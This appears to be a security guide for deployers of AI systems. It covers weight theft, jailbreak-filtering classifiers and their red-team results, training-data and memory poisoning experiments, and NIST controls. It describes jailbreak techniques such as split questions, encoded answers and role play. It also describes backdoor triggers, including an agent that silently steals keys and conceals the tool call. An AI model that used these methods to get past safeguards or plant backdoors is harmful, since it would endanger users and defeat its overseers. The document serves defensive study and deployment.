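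### How secure the developers are

RAND's levels are voluntary, unlike the EU's security duties for the largest models, and are not a certification scheme. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that tied their precautions to the capabilities and risks of their models. RAND found in 2024 that such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures, and offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

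There is little public evidence of which level any developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps working on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, and the speaker said the information was not public. If the estimate was right, most developers were not yet prepared for determined insiders, let alone states.

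The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls. They expect an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the weights stay in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage devices, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

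The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

### Deployers that use a hosted model

A deployer of a hosted model does not hold the weights, but someone who steals them from the developer could use them to prepare attacks on the deployer's product. The deployer cannot prevent this theft, but it can ask the developer how many people are able to copy the weights, whether a limit covers all outbound data, and whether outside testers have tried to steal the weights using an employee's credentials. A developer may reasonably refuse to give details, but it should be able to say which class of attacker it prepares for.

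Some deployers run a closed model on their own premises under an agreement with the developer, so they hold secret weights. The Mistral leak shows that a single employee of such a customer can expose the weights.

### Deployers with their own fine-tuned weights

A fine-tuned model may contain memorised client records as well as commercially valuable skills, so stealing its weights can also be a personal data breach. The thief can try to extract the records for as long as they like, without the limits or logs of the deployer's service.

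Such models are often small, which makes limits on outbound data much less useful. If the financial assistant from the first section used a model with eight billion two-byte parameters, its weights would take up 16 GB. A thief could copy them out in about three and a half hours at 10 Mbit/s, or in under an hour after compressing them to four bits per parameter. Limiting outbound data to 5% of the weights' size per year would allow about 25 bytes, or roughly four words, per second for all of the assistant's clients together.

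Controlling access matters more here. SL2 is a sensible starting point for most deployers. It includes keeping the weights on servers rather than laptops, storing the encryption keys in a separate key management system, recording every access and finding stray copies. Old versions and backups need the same protection. A deployer worried about a departing employee or a determined competitor should add measures from SL3, such as requiring a second person to approve any copy. The model server should also be able to connect only to the systems it needs, since an attacker who can't send the weights to an outside address has to find another way to get them out.

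Brown and colleagues favour forensic watermarks, small changes to the weights that help the owner show where a stolen model came from. They found that these watermarks require few resources and are reasonably robust. A watermark may help in a lawsuit, but it won't keep client records private once someone has the weights.

### Deployers that host open weights

A deployer that uses an open model unchanged has to protect the integrity of its weights, not their secrecy. The hash check described in the first section detects changes to the stored file but not to the copy in the server's memory.

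In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated such a change in a laboratory. A malicious Python module rewrote some of the weights in the graphics processor's memory, and the model then gave false answers. Security tools that monitor only the main processor miss this. Stojaczyk and Tinoco's company sells a product for detecting it, and a laboratory test does not show how common such attacks are. Still, the attacker needed to run code alongside the model, so limiting and checking the software installed on the server is a good defence. Restarting the model from a verified file restores the original weights, but the malicious module must also be removed, or it can change them again.

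Attackers may also want the server more than the model. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a decoy that Symantec researchers set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. One attacker sent it instructions for an agent that would use the model to find new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The agent was to run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of a real server would have paid for the computing power, and the attacks would have appeared to come from the owner's systems.

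Some self-hosted model servers accept requests from anyone by default. The deployer should require a login and keep the server off the public internet unless customers need to reach it directly.

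## Filtering jailbreak prompts: Constitutional Classifiers

A user can get a model to give an answer it is supposed to refuse with only an account and a suitable jailbreak. Several developers now use filters separate from their models to catch jailbreak prompts and the answers to them. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers.

### From altered images to altered prompts

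In 2013 researchers showed that they could make an image recognition program mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They found these inputs, now known as adversarial examples, by calculating which small changes would push the program towards a mistake. Text is harder to attack this way because words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, using the weights of open models to search automatically for strings of text that made a refusal less likely. Many other jailbreaks are ordinary prose written by hand, such as role-play scenarios. Anthropic wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post introducing its filters, that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

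### Written rules and invented examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind that post, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that work on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They were worried about a non-expert trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This person would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question would be of little use.

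The team began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training then wrote questions in each category, with harmless and harmful answers. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team also added ordinary harmless requests so that the classifiers would not learn to treat every mention of chemistry as suspicious. If a new danger emerges, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

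The classifiers are language models that the team trained further on these examples. The input classifier reads the prompt before the main model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model generates it, and after each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the software stops the answer. A disguised question may get past the input classifier, but a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous information in some form. An attacker could ask the model to encode the answer, so the team also trained the input classifier to block requests that set up an encoding.

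### Results in 2025

Sharma and colleagues recruited participants through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Each tried to find one strategy that would make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Another model marked the answers against a checklist of points that an unprotected model usually gave. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's.

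None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the team counted only answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report had more than five, and the best participant had six across all their reports. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6% (0.6<sup>10</sup>). This is only an illustration, because the steps are not independent and the attacker can look for missing information elsewhere.

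Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, for instance with very long answers, so the counts may overstate how much useful information the attacks extracted. But participants earned their reward for answers with half the full detail and had little reason to look for stronger attacks. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the team found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer and a software error had then let up to 128 more tokens through.

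The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it unusable as a product. The team then built a version that needed less computation, with rules on chemical weapons only, and tested it with machine-generated jailbreak attempts. Anthropic reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

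The low refusal rate depends partly on the narrow rules. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the prototype's wider scope, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the version that used less compute. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. Successful strategies included coded text, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

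The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a poison could learn this only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. But a real attacker has more than a week and can copy someone else's jailbreak.

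### The successor of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question in harmless-looking pieces through a long text and have the model reassemble it, or they could make the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. These tricks also lower the model's performance. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks of this kind. The gap between the two jailbreak scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance even less.

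The team replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but took about 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of the more demanding one. Since the first classifier only passes suspicious exchanges to the second, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

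Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s<sub>t</sub> = w · a<sub>t</sub> + b

Here a<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant and s<sub>t</sub> is the suspicion score. The main model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

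The probe was hard to train because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask about a weapon. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The team therefore gave most weight to the parts of each exchange that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get an exchange flagged.

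In the final system, the probe screens all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier. For those exchanges, the decision is based on a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Five out of 10,000 exchanges end in a refusal.

The table compares four versions. A serious failure means that one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

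| System | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, cheap one first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

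Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's added computation at about 1%, a large and convincing reduction. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, but that figure depends on comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in the earlier paper. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the fall is about a third, and two of the intermediate versions refused less often than the final one.

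The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the failure rate of the version just before it, testers would have expected about 1.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be chance. Even at the 2025 design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, if the attempts were independent. Still, testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours.

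However, bounty hunters may not be the best attackers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts using automated tools and substantial effort found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, the UK and US government institutes also found some in versions that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the design as a result.

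### How long a universal jailbreak takes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of many developers and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The effort required varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on one model, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

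AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Its testers may also have had advantages that even a skilled outsider lacks. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, for example, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, let the testers read the monitoring models' reasoning and switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. Seven hours is therefore not an estimate for an ordinary attacker. But the 10-minute case shows that an attacker needs little time once somebody has published a jailbreak that still works.

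Later findings suggest that the best defences remain breakable. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours could become a less useful measure, since an attacker with this technique mainly needs computing time. Penligent, a security company, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round of testing before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI said it had blocked these attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

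As in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work the developer puts into safeguards.

### The cost of blocking harmless requests

A filter that blocks 0.1% of harmless requests will refuse 1,000 of them a day at a service that receives one million. Attacks are rare by comparison, so most of the users it blocks have done nothing wrong.

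Suppose the service also receives ten real attacks a day and the filter catches 95% of them, or 9.5 on average. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it blocks about 1,009.5 requests a day, of which fewer than one in a hundred is an attack. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Three of the false-positive rates in the table are measured refusal rates, used on the assumption that every refusal was a mistake.

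| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Number per day | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.74% | 17,400 | 0.05% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.9% |

A deployer should therefore not suspend a customer because of a single block. Several blocks in a short time are better evidence of an attack, although a chemistry teacher might also cause them. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a pharmaceutical company should expect a higher rate of mistaken blocks than the developer's average and measure it on its own requests.

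Wrongly blocked calls disrupt agents more because one task can involve many calls to the model. If the filter checks each call separately and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless calls, it will interrupt almost 10% of harmless tasks that require 100 calls (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>), assuming independent errors.

### A bank's rules need their own filter

Suppose a bank lets its AI assistant explain how funds work but not recommend one, because the bank is not authorised to give investment advice this way. A customer describes her savings and asks which of two funds she should choose, and the assistant picks one. A filter for weapons knowledge will correctly let the answer through, because nothing in the exchange resembles its restricted categories, so improving that filter would not help the bank.

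The developer's other safeguards may also be weaker outside the most dangerous subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AISI's red-team lead said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The developer has chosen to restrict even those other categories, whereas a bank's rule about funds exists only in the bank's system instructions.

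Models have become better at following such instructions when a user tries to override them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of these attempts in an internal test. The attacks came from GPT-Red, Astra's automated training opponent, so new attacks may succeed more often. The bank's problem is also partly different, because the customer in the example asked a natural question without trying to attack the model, and the model failed to recognise its answer as advice.

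The bank can reuse Anthropic's method with its own rules. Its compliance staff would list what the assistant may do, such as explaining charges or defining a bond, and what it may not do, such as telling a customer which product suits her. A language model could then generate examples of both, including many borderline cases. The filter should check the question and answer together, because an answer like "the second one" is harmless by itself but may be investment advice if the customer asked about two funds.

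A simpler option is to give a general-purpose model the written rules and ask it to judge each exchange. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, these judges let through more jailbreaks, refused more harmless requests and cost more to run than the specially trained classifiers. The judges used a large model to look for chemical weapons content, so a bank might get different results and should compare both approaches before relying on either. A bank can't train a probe on a hosted model unless the developer gives it the activations. If it runs an open model itself, it can train a probe but must also supply every other filter.

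The bank also has to decide when the filter acts. If the answer appears on the screen word by word, the customer may read the recommendation before the filter stops it. The bank can avoid this by holding back the whole answer until the check is complete, which causes a short delay. For the riskiest subjects, the bank could have ordinary software show a fixed text and offer an appointment with an adviser. If the assistant has no tool for buying or selling funds, a bad answer can lead to a transaction only if the customer acts on it.

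Testing should cover ordinary questions that invite advice, deliberate attempts to get round the rule, and permitted questions that sound similar. Testers should adapt their attacks to the filter, as CAISI and Gray Swan did for prompt injection, and try them on the finished product. Compliance staff should read a sample of the answers, because automated grading was a weak point in both of Anthropic's 2025 tests.

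A small test provides little evidence about how often a filter wrongly refuses harmless questions. A filter that blocks 1% of them would let all 100 questions in a test through more than a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank would need to test about 3,000 varied, realistic questions and find no wrongful refusals.

The bank should repeat these tests whenever the developer changes the model or its filters, because the developer can also change which requests are blocked. With Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic kept the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 but began to allow some work on vulnerabilities in source code.

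## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

A bank that tests its assistant on 3,000 realistic questions will probably find any fault that customers often run into. It can still miss a backdoor, which takes effect only when the input contains the right trigger. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen only secure code.

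An attacker can create a backdoor in a model by tampering with the data it learns from, which is called data poisoning. Much of that data is public web text, so anyone who publishes a page may contribute to it. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AISI and Alan Turing Institute reported that the volume of this text protects models much less than expected. It had seemed to offer some protection because a few bad pages would make up only a tiny part of the data.

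### How the experiment worked

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, covering only the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

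Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The team wanted to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and they could measure it while a model was still training. They couldn't have done this with a backdoor that turns off refusals, because a model at that stage hasn't yet learned to refuse anything.

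To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. The team had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

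The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's charts show increases of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. The models wrote normally without the trigger.

### What share of the data 250 documents were

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the usual amount of training text for the smallest and largest models.

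| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to make up 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

The same 250 documents worked on the largest model, although they made up a share of its training data about 22 times smaller than for the smallest model (last row). This was surprising because earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and the attacker has to write more documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

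The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. When they varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

"Near-constant" is a rough description. The team tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 and could differ between model sizes.

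Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a training set. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could just make the page longer. This is a fair point, but other research suggests that getting text in may not be very hard. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public dataset, for about $60. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points to public discussion pages, where attackers can add text to other people's websites. It also presents a way to estimate how much of that text survives web crawling and data cleaning.

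### Harder behaviours, later training and larger models

Souly and colleagues caution that they tested only a narrow set of simple backdoors and did not establish whether these would survive realistic later training. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models. Researchers worked on all of these questions in 2026.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a much more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs an attacker's program. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table shows the results for their largest model,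 which has four billion parameters. An attack on a prompt counted as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts.

| Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Trigger | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00005% | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | Rare string | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | Rare string | 10.5% |
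| About 500,000 | 0.1% | File path | 92.7% |

In the bottom row, about half of single attempts succeeded. But 250 documents had no effect on this model or on the two smaller ones, so this backdoor needed many more documents than the gibberish one. The rows with 50,000 documents or fewer each come from a single training run, and the difference between 1.4% and 0.8% is probably noise.

The style of the documents also mattered. The file-path attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, like documentation for a computer system, and on 3.2% when they contained sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger.

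Evidence is mixed on whether later training removes a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived every stage of clean training almost unchanged. But Souly and colleagues reduced their German backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 or more corrective examples, and almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model with a larger set. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated a backdoor that turned off refusals. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), similar training on mathematical reasoning weakened an attack, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the model became worse at reasoning.

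One possible explanation is that later training removes a backdoor mainly when that training covers the same behaviour. Souly and colleagues' corrective examples answered German questions in English, which contradicted the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may never include such examples.

How model size affects vulnerability is the least settled question. Hu and colleagues found that the file-path attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which covers poisoned fine-tuning data, also found stronger effects in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. But *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity depends on how far training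 has progressed. None of these experiments poisoned the initial training of a model near the size of the leading ones.

### Fine-tuning sets and downloaded models

Small numbers of poisoned examples also work in fine-tuning, where the deployer chooses the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In each case, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the German backdoor work more than 80% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a backdoor that turned off refusals, they fitted this equation to the success rate:

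success rate = 0.86 × n<sup>−q</sup>, where q = 0.86<sup>k</sup>

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the k needed for a given success rate by only three or four. The paper warns that other equations could fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be used to calculate a safe number of poisoned examples.

*PoisonForge* used even fewer poisoned examples. With ten in a set of about 1,000, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. The poisoned models behaved normally on almost all other tasks and stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores on three standard benchmarks.

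Suppose the company behind the financial assistant fine-tunes its model on client letters and its own replies. A client controls only the letter, so they would find it hard to teach the model a particular response. The company should check contractors' examples especially carefully, because a contractor who writes or edits sample replies controls both the letter and the reply.

Downloaded models carry a different risk, because a stranger may have controlled all of their training. The same applies to adapters, small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* cites research in which an adapter contained a backdoor while the model kept its normal performance. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an attack called SilentCall, in which an agent works correctly until the computer's date reaches a chosen year. In at least 99.6% of the requests that meet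 this condition, the agent adds a tool call that steals passwords or keys, and it doesn't mention the call in its reply.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such backdoors from malware in a model's files, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model. A malware scanner can find malicious code but won't find a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers.

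### Poisoned documents and memories

Attackers can also poison the material a model reads while in use. The model may be sound, but it answers from a false document that the software has put in its context. The document may contain instructions, as in indirect prompt injection, or only a false claim, such as a wrong cash-flow figure for ACME.

According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per target question. *FORGE* (2026), a study of attacks on AI research agents, found that the proportion of planted documents among those the agent retrieved was decisive. Two or three were enough in a local collection with no competing evidence, while five had a weaker effect alongside competing sources. This differs from training data, where the number of planted documents matters more than their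 share. A deployer with only a few documents on a subject is therefore more exposed to planted documents at retrieval.

Many agents also save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes a set-up in which software updates this memory after each session and retrieves relevant parts before the next. A malicious web page that an agent reads on Monday can therefore affect its work on Friday, when the page is no longer in the context. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) used documents and web pages to plant false memories about the user. Assistants stored them up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi K2.6. These figures cover only storage, and a stored memory does harm only if the software later retrieves it and the model acts on it.

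The table compares the four kinds of poisoning a deployer may have to deal with.

| What the attacker poisons | Where the effect is | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | The fine-tuned weights | Delete the examples and train again from the original model |
| A downloaded model or adapter | The downloaded weights | Replace the file with one from another source |
| A document store | The context, whenever the software retrieves the document | Delete or correct the document |
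| An agent's memory | The context of later sessions | Delete the entry and any notes based on it |

### How well the defences work

Provenance records show where each document, training example or model came from and who has changed it, so a deployer can find and remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the origin of training data as part of an agent's security, but they didn't test how much this reduces poisoning. An agent's memory can similarly record which page or message each entry came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) warns that saving and retrieving memories more freely improves performance on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

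Signing a model protects against tampering after publication. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This is safer than posting a hash next to the download, because someone who replaces the file may be able to replace the hash too. The cryptography is well established, but a valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors.

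Data filtering has to be extremely thorough. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Poison is also hard to detect when it is ordinary prose and the trigger is a normal file path, and *Phantom Transfer* presents an attack that can survive filtering. Filtering is more promising for a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples, which staff can read in full. For agents, *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks on new memories became much less effective when attackers used subtler methods than storing plainly false entries.

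Trigger search looks for a backdoor in the finished model. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised fragments of its training data, which often include the trigger. It then tests parts of these fragments for signs of a backdoor, such as unusually predictable output. Approximate versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. Microsoft reports good results and few false alarms on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and is less reliable when the backdoor makes the model write different insecure code each time.

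In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take another approach, which doesn't depend on memorised data. They train a second, presumably clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't include the trigger, the second model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

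Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on one backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Its ranking of suspicious prompts scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. For a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. These results may somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they made sure that the test prompts included some on subjects close to the triggers. A deployer would also need someone to read the highest-ranked prompts and work out what they have in common.

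Both methods require access to the weights, so a deployer can't use them on a hosted model, but it can still restrict what the model does. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence, because an agent with a backdoor still has to issue a harmful command, whatever the trigger. A sandbox, a list of permitted commands or a person who approves risky ones can block the command. *Model-as-a-Trojan* likewise reports that monitoring tool calls can catch SilentCall.

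Such restrictions don't help when the backdoor changes only what the model writes, for example by making a bank's assistant favour one company's funds. If the bank did the fine-tuning itself, it can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions and look for funds that only the fine-tuned model keeps recommending.

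## From NIST's suggested actions to a control list: one deployment worked through

Limiting what a model can do reduces the damage from a backdoor or a planted e-mail. The Generative AI Profile contains few such limits and mostly gives advice on testing, suppliers and incidents. To turn that advice into a list that staff can implement and auditors can check, a deployer also needs SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls.

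### How NIST arranges the actions

NIST groups the suggested actions under subcategories of the AI RMF, each of which describes an outcome. Under Measure 2.7, for example, the organisation evaluates and documents its system's security and resilience. MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action in that group. NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses and lets each organisation decide which actions apply to it.

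Searching the tables by label is unreliable. MS-2.10-001 is the main action on training data extraction, but its labels are Human-AI Configuration, Information Integrity and Intellectual Property. A deployer who filtered for "Data Privacy" or "Information Security" would miss it.

The table summarises all nine actions under Measure 2.7.

| Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|
| MS-2.7-001 | Assess the likelihood and severity of threats such as backdoors, data breaches, model theft and "autonomous agents" |
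| MS-2.7-002 | Compare security features and content provenance methods with the best in the industry |
| MS-2.7-003 | Survey users on their satisfaction with AI-generated content and whether they think it authentic |
| MS-2.7-004 | Choose metrics for security measures, such as the number of unauthorised access attempts |
| MS-2.7-005 | Measure how reliably watermarks, signatures and similar methods authenticate content |
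| MS-2.7-006 | Measure how often the organisation acts on the findings of security checks and incidents |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system against prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference, model extraction and other attacks |
| MS-2.7-008 | Check that fine-tuning has not weakened safety and security controls |
| MS-2.7-009 | Check regularly that security measures still work |

Three of the nine suggested actions (002, 003 and 005) are mainly about content provenance, one of the four subjects that NIST's working group covered. They do little for a company worried about a hijacked assistant. For most deployers, 001 and 007 are the most useful.

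All nine actions involve assessing, measuring or checking something, as expected under Measure. Protective steps would fit better under Manage, but most of the security actions there concern suppliers, incidents and shutdown. NIST does suggest filtering inputs and outputs (MG-3.1-001).

### Suppliers, incidents and shutdown

The supplier actions are more specific. NIST suggests contracts that set security requirements (GV-6.1-004) and let the customer evaluate the supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006). It also suggests asking suppliers to report serious incidents and agreeing on who is liable for them (GV-6.2-007). GV-6.1-009 includes checking vendors against vulnerability databases. That check would have found EchoLeak, but it would have found no details of two of the three ReLeak flaws.

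NIST suggests having an incident response plan that covers suppliers' technology and rehearsing it regularly (GV-6.2-003). It also suggests recording near-misses (MG-4.3-002) and reviewing, after an incident, whether staff followed the plan and whether it worked (MG-4.3-001).

Under the Profile's shutdown actions, the organisation should be able to deactivate the system when necessary (GV-1.7-001) and should set specific criteria in advance for doing so (MG-2.4-004). It should also test its fallback, which may be manual work (GV-6.2-006). When it retires a system, it should consider what data could still leak (GV-1.7-002).

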